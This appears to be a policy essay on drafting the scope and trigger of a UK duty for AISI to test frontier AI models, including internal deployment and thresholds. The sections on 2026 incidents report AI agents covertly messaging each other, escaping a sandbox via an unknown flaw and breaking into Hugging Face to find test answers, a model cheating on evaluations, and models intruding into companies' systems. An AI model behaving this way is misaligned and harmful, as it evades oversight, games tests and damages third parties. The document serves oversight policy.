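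A developer could still avoid (1)(c) by weakening a safeguard that AISI had never listed. AISI should therefore list the safeguards it relied on at the end of each test, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens or a limit on how many accounts one person can open. Some products send each request to one of several models, and the developer can replace one of those models without any visible change, so the clause should apply to every set of weights behind the product.

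AISI can check these comparisons only if the old version still exists. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base version of a modified model so that testers can trace a harmful output to the original or the later changes. The Act could require developers to keep the weights, safeguards and tools of the last tested version until AISI has tested its successor.

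## Covering models used only inside the company

Neither a duty to submit each model before release nor a duty triggered by supply to UK users would cover a model that its developer never releases. Staff may use a model for months before any outsider can, and for much of that time it is likely to be the company's most capable model. This use, known as internal deployment, includes writing software, running experiments and helping to build the next model.

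### Why developers keep models to themselves

Some of the delay is ordinary work, as a developer may spend weeks on post-training, safety tests and filters before a model is fit to sell. Governments can also delay a release. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July 2026, after a delay requested by the US government over cybersecurity concerns, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026). Other models stay internal because they are research projects never meant for sale, or because they cost too much to run for millions of customers. A developer may also hold back a strong model so that competitors can't distil it.

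Caution can also delay a model's release. Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic can still use those models itself, and a duty triggered by release would not apply to them in the meantime.

An internal model is also less tested and less protected than one on sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that during research, the company keeps a model in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. During internal deployment, it tests the model's behaviour and monitors it closely. At external deployment, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. That order makes sense for misuse, because a few thousand employees are less likely than the public to ask for help with a pathogen. But an internal model may have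 access to the company's source code, chips and unreleased weights, and if staff use it to build its successor, they may pass on its faults.

Toh argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that developers extend their safety policies to internal deployment and, before using a model internally, test it for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend.

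### Release to selected partners

Between internal use and public release, a developer may give a model to a few chosen organisations. According to CSIS, Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. The partners could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate* (Harvey, 2026) reported that OpenAI likewise previewed GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in June.

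A clause that refers to "public release" would not cover this stage. A developer could give a model to 50 companies with a million employees in total and still say it hadn't released the model to the public. A clause that refers to "supply to UK users" would cover this stage only if one of those companies was in Britain. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and its sister model Fable. If the duty had depended on supply to the UK, the directive could have stopped it from applying. AISI was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 by late July.

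It would be safer to start the duty when anyone outside the developer's corporate group first gets access. California's SB 53 defines deployment roughly this way, as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A UK clause needs a similar exception, or developers would have a reason to avoid outside testers.

Making partners wait 28 days would delay defenders in starting to repair their software. The Act could instead let partners begin at once, provided that AISI gets access on the same day. If partners use the model on the developer's own servers, the developer can still withdraw it after seeing AISI's results, which it couldn't do with published weights.

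### What the incidents of 2026 show about timing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well two models could hack, and had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. The agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI, then used a previously unknown flaw in it to get out of the sandbox and onto the internet.

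The attack came after weeks of warnings. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. Another team found more evidence on 27 June, and an outage on 5 July led to a security investigation. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, looking for the answers to their test, and OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

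About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released and has since shut down. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale two days before the attack. Under a duty to submit models 28 days before release, AISI would have received Sol by 11 June but would never have received the research model.

An outside test found a warning sign in Sol. On 26 June METR (2026) reported that Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated with the same tools. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Fifteen days after the report, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems to get answers. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. OpenAI had no obligation to change its own tests in response to the result.

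The Claude incidents also happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that one outside partner had built all four tests.

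Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The company found it in August and disclosed it on 9 September. A search of 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. A developer can take seven months to discover what its unreleased model did, so a duty that begins when the developer notices a problem would begin too late.

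In its own testing, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol across 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model's actions affected real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately connected the models to the internet, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

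| Model and incident | Was the model public? | Would a pre-release duty have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model, Hugging Face, July | No, and OpenAI never released it | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hugging Face, July | Yes, for two days | Yes, before 9 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | No, Anthropic released it the next month | Yes, but possibly only after the incident |
| Claude Mythos 5, outside partner's test, disclosed on 30 July | Not on general release | Only if the duty covered release to partners |
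| Claude Mythos 5, AISI's test, July | Not on general release | Only if the duty covered release to partners, and AISI already had access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's test, July | Yes | Yes, before 9 July |

The other two incidents disclosed on 30 July would depend in the same way on whether Anthropic had released the model before the test.

An earlier trigger would not necessarily have prevented any of these incidents, because they all happened during testing. If OpenAI had sent its research model to AISI before running its own tests, AISI would have been the first to run the same risky evaluation, in the same month that its own safeguards failed. AISI might have learned that the model was unusually persistent, but only a properly isolated sandbox would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents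 to poor operational security as well as faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Tests required by the duty can check for that willingness, but a separate rule is needed to make test environments secure.

### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What AISI can test by then | Cost in secrecy | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Nothing yet, though it can review the plan and security | Reveals the developer's strategy and timing | None if the developer only has to notify AISI |
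| End of pre-training | Knowledge of dangerous subjects, but little of how the finished model will behave | Reveals an unfinished model | Small if post-training continues during the test |
| First internal use | Most abilities, and behaviour as an agent | Reveals a model whose existence may be secret | Days or weeks for staff, if they must wait |
| First use for AI research | Research ability, and any tendency to sabotage the work | Reveals the model and possibly research methods | Slows the company's own progress |
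| First outside access | A nearly finished model and its first safeguards | Smaller, because partners already know of the model | Holds up partners, including those repairing software |
| Public release | The finished model and its safeguards | Small | Can postpone a launch |

The first two triggers are too early to be the only ones. A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text about chemistry, but it is poor at following instructions or carrying out a long task, so AISI would underestimate it. "End of training" is also hard to define in law, because a developer may resume reinforcement learning at any time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls instead for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. AISI could read those documents without testing every version of the model.

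First internal use is the most promising point for a full test, but a drafter has to define "use". If it includes the developer's own evaluations, the duty starts almost as soon as the model exists. If it excludes them, it could have missed OpenAI's research model, depending on whether staff were also using the model for other work. The second version is still better for a testing duty, since AISI could not usefully test a model before the developer had tried it at all. It needs protection against a company that calls everyday use "testing":

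> (1) A developer must give AISI access to a covered model no later than the day its staff first use the model for any purpose other than training or testing it.
>
> (2) Use is not testing if the developer relies on the model's output in other work.
>
> (3) A developer must not use the model to design, train or improve another AI model until AISI has had access for 14 days.
>
> (4) A developer must give AISI access to the current version of the model no later than the day any person outside its corporate group first receives access for any purpose other than testing it.

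Paragraph (3) is based on a voluntary commitment by Anthropic. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more capable). AISI could run its tests in that period without delaying Anthropic any further. Other developers have not made the same commitment, and Anthropic can end its experiment at any time.

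How much work a developer loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model would make a team 10% faster than the previous model did, the team loses about a day and a half of work by using the older one for the 14 days. If it would double the team's speed, the team loses 14 days of work at the old pace. That would give the developer a much stronger reason to resist the rule, but it would also give AISI a much stronger reason to examine the model first.

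Research use is hard to separate from other work. An engineer might ask the new model to fix a bug in software that both the payroll department and the training team use. Guidance could treat any change to training or evaluation code as research, and the developer could block the model from those files for 14 days. This would not catch an employee who copied an idea from the model by hand, but that matters less than hundreds of agents working on the code all day.

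The clause also needs a different link to Britain. An unreleased model in a Californian data centre has no British users, so the duty would have to apply to any developer that sells another AI model or service in the UK. This uses an element of whole-company regulation. It is the part of the duty that American developers and their government would be most likely to resist, because it would require a company to show a British public body a model it had not yet offered to anyone in Britain.

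### What other laws and proposals require

SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round their oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. State law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the general approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. However, SB 53 does not give the state access to internal models.

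*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Politico story, reports that SB 53 also didn't require OpenAI to disclose the July attack on Hugging Face. The law's definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or injury. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposed requirement closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it wouldn't cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research.

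The EU AI Act partly covers the period before a model is marketed. Its two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can fall during training, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer that sells a model in Europe must therefore assess risks from the model's development, but one that never markets the model there has a good argument that the Act does not apply.

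Britain has no equivalent. After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient controls on "internal pre-release deployment, training and containment" as the fourth of ten gaps and called for action on each. Its report refers to "enforceable containment" and treats this gap separately from access to models and from safety evidence before release. A drafter could follow that division by starting the testing duty at first internal use and applying a containment rule from the first training run.

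California may go much further. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for independent safety testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

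Testing at every stage would suit AISI less well. If ten developers each built two large models a year and AISI tested each model at four stages, it would run 80 tests a year, more than five times its present number. California has more options for sharing the work because Governor Newsom recently signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. A UK Act could similarly let approved auditors check the early stages and reserve AISI's specialists for first internal use and first outside access.

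### Secrecy, unfinished models and models nobody has announced

Developers will object that early access endangers trade secrets. An unreleased model may be worth billions of pounds, and even the news that it exists could help a competitor or move a share price. AISI can reduce the risk by testing the model on the developer's own computers, without taking a copy of the weights. The Act could make it a crime for an official to disclose what they learn. It should also exempt the test records from freedom of information requests, because the existing exemption for trade secrets does not apply when disclosure is in the public interest.

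However, the developer shouldn't decide what AISI may see. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate the July attack and gave them six days. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI did not let the researchers use the research model behind 95% of the agents, and restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the activity had begun in May. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them, but a statutory tester bound by the same limits would add little to the voluntary system.

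A more practical objection is that a model in post-training may have new weights every day, so a result from Monday may not hold on Friday. AISI could test the first version that staff use and retest only after a material gain that would trigger a new test of a released model. The developer could keep improving the model during the 14 days, as long as it saved the version under test. Early results would be less reliable than those from a final test, and AISI should not treat a good early result as clearance for release.

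The hardest problem is knowing that an unannounced model exists. Each of the four main options for the scope clause would find it differently:

- A compute threshold would require the developer to report the run while it was under way. AISI could look for unreported runs in cloud records and electricity use, but a small research model might stay below the threshold.
- A cost threshold could point AISI to heavy spending on chips or cloud services. Company accounts usually appear months later and don't list spending by model. A revenue test would find nothing, because an unreleased model earns no revenue.
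- A capability trigger would depend almost entirely on the developer, since AISI can't screen a model it has never heard of. Occasionally a company might give itself away by publishing results that its public models could not produce.
- Designation would work for known companies, through the quarterly lists of their models, but not for newcomers.

All four depend to some extent on honest reporting, so the Act needs other sources of information. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. An embedded evaluator would probably notice a model that hundreds of employees were using, though perhaps not one that a small team kept to itself. Legal protection for whistleblowers would let members of that team tell AISI about the model without losing their jobs.

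## Keeping the rule current and hard to avoid

Every numerical threshold in a scope clause reflects the AI that existed when Parliament debated it, so the clause needs a way to be updated. Ideally the process would be quick, because a developer that finds a gap can use it until someone with the power to close it does.

### Act, regulations or notice

Parliament could fix the threshold in the Act, let ministers change it by regulations that both Houses approve, or let AISI set it by published notice.

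| Where the threshold is | Realistic time to change it | Parliament's control |
|---|---|---|
| In the Act | A year or more | Full, including line-by-line amendment |
| In regulations | Six months to a year, or days in an emergency | Approve or reject, but not amend |
| In an AISI notice | Days or weeks | None, unless the Act adds some |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, was still before Parliament a year later. Ministers can rush a bill through in days, as they did for Northern Rock, but they are unlikely to do so for a FLOP threshold unless something has already gone wrong. American banking law illustrates the risk of long gaps between changes. Bommasani and colleagues cite the $250bn asset threshold above which American banks face closer supervision. Congress set it at $50bn in 2010 and did not raise it until 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209bn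 in assets, was below the new threshold when it failed in March 2023, though people still dispute how much the change contributed.

Regulations are faster. Both Houses usually vote within about two months of receiving a draft, but consultation and drafting come first, and the Online Safety Act's thresholds took 16 months. An Act can let emergency regulations take effect at once, but they lapse unless both Houses approve them within a set period, often 28 or 40 days. Regulations get little scrutiny, though, and the Commons has not rejected any since 1979.

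The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee checks bills for powers that Parliament should not hand to ministers. Its 2021 report *Democracy Denied?* argued that too much law-making had moved from Parliament to the government. The committee is especially wary of "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend an Act by regulation. The objection is a strong one here, because whoever sets the threshold decides which companies must give the state access to their most valuable models, and could change the threshold to favour one company.

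The objection is stronger when the power is wider. A clause saying "The Secretary of State may amend the definition of a covered model" would let a minister include a spelling checker or exclude OpenAI. A power to move one number between 10^25 and 10^27, after publishing AISI's advice, would be much harder to abuse. Replacing compute with another measure needs a wider power, but the Act could list the permitted measures, such as compute, spending and screening scores, and let ministers choose among them by regulation. AISI would then use notices for technical matters, such as how to count operations, and for urgent individual cases.

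### The EU's unused power

The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. It adopts a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission says it could change the number or add further thresholds.

It does not appear to have done either. The 10^25 figure dates from 2023, and by July 2025 many people thought it was out of date. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission promised to brief governments in September.

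LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The note gave low priority to the other criteria for systemic risk, even though the Commission would use them to identify a dangerous model below the threshold. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

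The legal procedure did not hold the Commission back. Part of the difficulty is that the threshold, like any fixed compute limit, has become both too broad and too narrow. The companies it covers will lobby for a higher threshold, and no comparable group is lobbying for a lower one.

The wording of Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act also allows delay. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads it as a statutory duty to update the thresholds "when necessary", whereas the Commission writes in its guidance that it "may" do so. In practice the Commission decides when an update is necessary. A UK Act should instead set a date by which the minister must either change the threshold or publish reasons for keeping it.

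### California's yearly recommendations

California's legislators considered stronger ways of updating the law's definitions before settling on a weak one. The vetoed bill SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's summary. An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. Legislators removed it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. The Department of Technology now makes yearly recommendations to the legislature on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

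The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of official reports, lists a deadline every January until 2039 and no report so far. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest.

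The legislature may also ignore the advice. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank that broadly supports SB 53, doubts that the department will persuade legislators to keep revising the threshold. Ziosi expects the choice of which companies to cover to help shape how California manages AI risk for years.

Governor Newsom moved faster when incidents alarmed him. On 18 September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to its AI safety laws, and the Governor of California published the results two days after that deadline. The order requested recommendations on embedded auditors, a "kill switch" and a wider definition of reportable incidents, but not on which developers the law should cover, which is still left to the yearly report. A UK Act should let events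 as well as dates start a review. The clearest example would be AISI finding a dangerous capability in a model below the threshold, which would prove that the threshold was too high.

### Thresholds that move automatically

Parliament could avoid some of this delay by writing the changes into the Act from the start. A threshold that rises on a schedule is the easiest for developers to plan around. Kumar and Manning cite research finding that the average compute of frontier models has grown four to five times a year, so the threshold might start at 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and rise 4.5-fold each year. By 2030 it would be about 9 × 10^27. But if training methods become twice as efficient every 16 months, the rate Reason Foundation gives, a developer in 2030 could match a 2027 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 2 × 10^25, less than 1/400 of that year's threshold.

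To keep covering the same level of ability, the scheduled threshold would have to fall by about 40% a year, to 6 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.5 × 10^25 in 2029. The extra testing might be more manageable than this sounds. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, even a tenfold cut, from 10^26 to 10^25, would add only about 14 new models in 2028, though the real number would be higher because their data miss many smaller models. The larger problem is that any schedule depends on a forecast, and nobody drafting one in 2025 could have allowed for the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that began in early 2026.

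The Act could instead use the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning modelled, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. It would keep AISI's workload steady but release models that are still dangerous. Suppose the largest run in December 2026 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and AISI tests a model trained with 6 × 10^25:

| | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 | 2.25 × 10^27 |
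| Threshold, at one-tenth of that | 5 × 10^25 | 2.25 × 10^26 |
| Compute needed to match the tested model | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Is such a model covered? | Yes | No |

The table uses the same two growth rates. After one year, a new model as capable as the tested one is below the threshold by a factor of six, so its developer would have no duties to AISI, whatever AISI had found in the tested model.

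One company's plans could also change every other developer's duties. In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest model accounted for 46% of the compute used for that year's models in 2020 but 15% in 2022. If total compute had been the same in both years, the threshold would have been about three times higher in 2020 than in 2022. A developer could exempt its own smaller models from the duty by training one very large model. AISI would also often have to estimate the figure that the threshold depended on.

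A fixed review date changes nothing by itself, as California may soon find. Its value depends on what happens if the minister does nothing. If the threshold expired at the review date, a busy or reluctant minister could end the duty by inaction. A safer rule would require AISI to publish a recommended threshold each year, within the range set by the Act, and give the minister 60 days to either put it to Parliament or publish reasons for refusing.

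The Act should also make the threshold harder to raise than to lower. Before any increase, AISI could have to show that it had tested models between the old and new figures and found no listed capability in any of them. Twenty clean results from randomly chosen models would be weak evidence, because up to about 14% of such models could still be dangerous. The evidence would be stronger if AISI had chosen the most capable models in the range and tried hard to bring out their worst abilities.

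### Notification and the power to ask

To apply a current threshold, AISI needs to know which models are close to it. The EU's duty to notify extends to the planning stage, before training begins, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

Waiting until a run reaches some fraction of the threshold would give too little warning. A developer with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, goes from half of 10^26 to the full figure in about two weeks. If the Act allowed 14 days to report the halfway point, the report could arrive as the model crossed the threshold. A halfway report is still a useful check on runs that grow unexpectedly, but the main duty should start with the plan:

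> A developer must notify AISI within 14 days of the date on which it first expects, or ought reasonably to expect, that a model will exceed the threshold.

Without the words "ought reasonably to expect", a company could avoid the duty by never writing down a forecast. The notice should state the planned compute, the likely end date and whether the developer intends to publish the weights.

Some developers will stay silent, whether in good faith or not. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. They cite a New York City law that requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools but lets each employer decide whether its tool is covered. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18, and could not tell whether the others were breaking the law or had decided that it didn't apply.

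AISI therefore needs a power to require facts from developers, including those that say they are not covered. If only covered developers had to answer, AISI would have to show that a developer was covered before it could get the facts needed to decide that. The clause could apply to "any person AISI has reason to believe has trained a general-purpose model, or supplied the computing for one".

The EU's AI Office has had a comparable power since 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to models, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a preference for informal technical talks, with formal powers used when talks are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first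 requests for information*. AISI could also try informal talks before using formal powers, and its existing relationships with developers would help.

### A general anti-avoidance rule

Specific rules can close the known gaps in a compute count, but developers will find others. For example, a laboratory could stop training a model just below the threshold and sell the weights for £1 to a company run by its former chief engineer. The company could then finish the training and license the model back to the laboratory. If the laboratory owns no shares in the company, a rule on connected companies might not apply.

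British tax law has faced this problem for far longer. The Finance Act 2013 introduced a general anti-abuse rule, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The double use of "reasonable" is deliberate. It protects a taxpayer whose conduct some sensible people would defend, even if others would not. A testing duty could adapt it:

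> (1) AISI may treat a model as covered if
> (a) a main purpose of an arrangement was to keep the model outside the testing duty, and
> (b) the arrangement cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action, having regard to the purpose of this Act.
>
> (2) Training a smaller or less capable model is not in itself such an arrangement.

The £1 sale would meet both conditions, but a laboratory that stopped at 9 × 10^25 because it ran out of money would meet neither. A product built from six specialised models, each below every threshold, is harder to judge. The design may be cheaper to run, and AISI would need the company's internal documents to learn whether avoiding the duty was also a main purpose.

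The obvious objection is that developers would be unsure whether the rule applies to them, since they can't calculate reasonableness as they can FLOP. Paragraph (2) removes some of the doubt, and a developer that loses the argument should only have to let its model be tested. Only developers that hide facts should be fined. AISI could also give rulings in advance. The tax rule has an independent panel that gives an opinion on each type of scheme, but it published its first opinion only in 2017, four years after the rule became law. A model would be obsolete by then, so AISI should get access first and the developer should argue its case afterwards.

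### Adding or removing one model

If a developer trains an exceptionally capable model with 10^25 FLOP, lowering the threshold to include it would also bring in dozens of ordinary models. AISI should instead be able to add that model alone, by issuing a notice that gives reasons and takes effect within seven days. The developer could appeal while testing went ahead.

To meet the Lords committee's likely objection, each notice could expire after 12 months. If AISI kept adding models of the same kind, the minister would have to ask Parliament to change the general rule. AISI could act quickly in an emergency but could not gradually rewrite the scope clause through individual notices.

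Removal should be just as quick. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must offer new reasons. Six months is a long wait when rivals may overtake the model in three. A UK developer could apply as soon as it had new evidence, for instance that AISI had cleared a stronger model of the same type.

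Nobody has much reason to challenge a wrongful removal in court, so AISI should publish its reasons for every removal and send them to the Commons business committee, which could question officials about any decision that looked like a favour. If AISI later found it had removed a model by mistake, it could add the model back with the same seven-day notice, unless the developer had published the weights in the meantime.

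## Trying the options on models of late 2026

A scope clause can use more than one test, and the word that joins the tests matters as much as the numbers in them. If the clause joins them with "and", a developer escapes the duty by failing any one test, but if it uses "or", the developer must fail them all. Parliament can also put the tests in sequence, so that an easily applied test picks out candidates and a more laborious one determines which of them AISI examines in full.

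### What "and" and "or" do to the errors

Suppose 1,000 models are released in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a test covers eight of the ten and 5% of the 990 harmless models. Suppose also that a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered, on average | Harmless models covered, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 8.0 | 50 |
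| Both tests ("and") | 6.4 | 2 |
| Either test ("or") | 9.6 | 97 |

Using "or" instead of "and" increases the number of models AISI has to examine from about nine to more than 100, but reduces the share of dangerous models that the duty doesn't cover from more than a third to almost none.

In practice, two tests often misclassify the same models. At $1 to $2 for an hour on an H100 chip, $100m buys between 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so joining a $100m cost threshold to a 10^26 compute threshold changes little, whether the word is "and" or "or". Joining a compute threshold to a screening test with "or" adds much more protection, because the threshold misses efficient models and the screening test misses models that underperform when tested.

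Joining conditions with "and", so that a developer must meet all of them to be covered, works worse than it appears in the table if developers try to avoid the duty, because they can choose whichever condition is easiest to fail. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds, so a company can avoid them by staying below either one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that these thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where a small step across a line brings a large jump in duties.

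Under a two-stage rule, AISI tests a model in full only if the model exceeds a compute floor and a screening test then flags it. This works if Parliament sets the floor so low that hardly any dangerous model falls below it. Suppose 99% of dangerous models exceed a floor of 10^24 operations and the screening test flags 90% of those. The rule then covers 89% of dangerous models. If Parliament raised the floor to 10^26 and half the dangerous models were below it, the rule would cover only 45% with the same screening test.

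LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that American regimes often pair a statutory definition with a more detailed one that an agency writes and updates. A UK Act could likewise set the floor and list the dangers, and leave the screening tests to AISI.

### How American bills combine their tests

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

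The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan, has the most elaborate combination of tests. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the original bill as pending before the House energy and commerce committee. The table gives the thresholds as they stood in July 2026, before Trahan revised the bill, taken from her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
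| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on each new model and on safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50m and has spent at least $1bn on AI development | Published safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5bn and has spent at least $10bn on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, which can see unredacted records at any time |

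Revenue and spending include affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, relied more on revenue. It applied only to developers with more than $50m in revenue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, and *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* puts the line for large developers at roughly 10^26 operations and $500m a year. A rich laboratory with no sales would have had no duties under that draft. The July bill put such a laboratory in the lowest tier, but its higher tiers still required both spending and revenue. A laboratory that spent $2bn over three years and sold nothing would therefore need no safety framework or audit. Changing "and" to "or" in the large tier would fix this without covering other high-revenue companies, such as supermarkets, because every tier also requires a model above 10^26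 operations.

The outside assessment is the nearest thing to a testing duty, and it applies only to the richest companies. That limit makes some sense for a continuing inspection of how a company governs itself, which is expensive, but less for testing a model, because a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has spent only $2bn.

The bill also defines catastrophic risk, but does not use the definition to decide whom it covers. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed such a risk imminently, but not a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that posed the same risk. The official running the scheme could raise the thresholds by regulation,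 but the summary describes no power to lower them, which would be the change needed if training keeps getting more efficient.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Mistakes in scope would therefore be more serious than under a testing duty, because the developer of a harmless model would have to wait for permission and not just for a test. Schiff's news release of 3 December, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as the most advanced and most dangerous AI development, but the most advanced AI is not always the most dangerous. An open-weight model a few months behind the leader may be more dangerous, because its developer can't withdraw it.

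The SAFE AI Act is closest to what AISI does. Under the discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment, whereas the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. Evaluators inside a company can notice a model that crosses no numerical threshold, so choosing the right companies matters more than defining the right models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as a set of duties on "frontier labs". Britain would find it harder to place evaluators inside these companies, because most of the relevant offices are in California.

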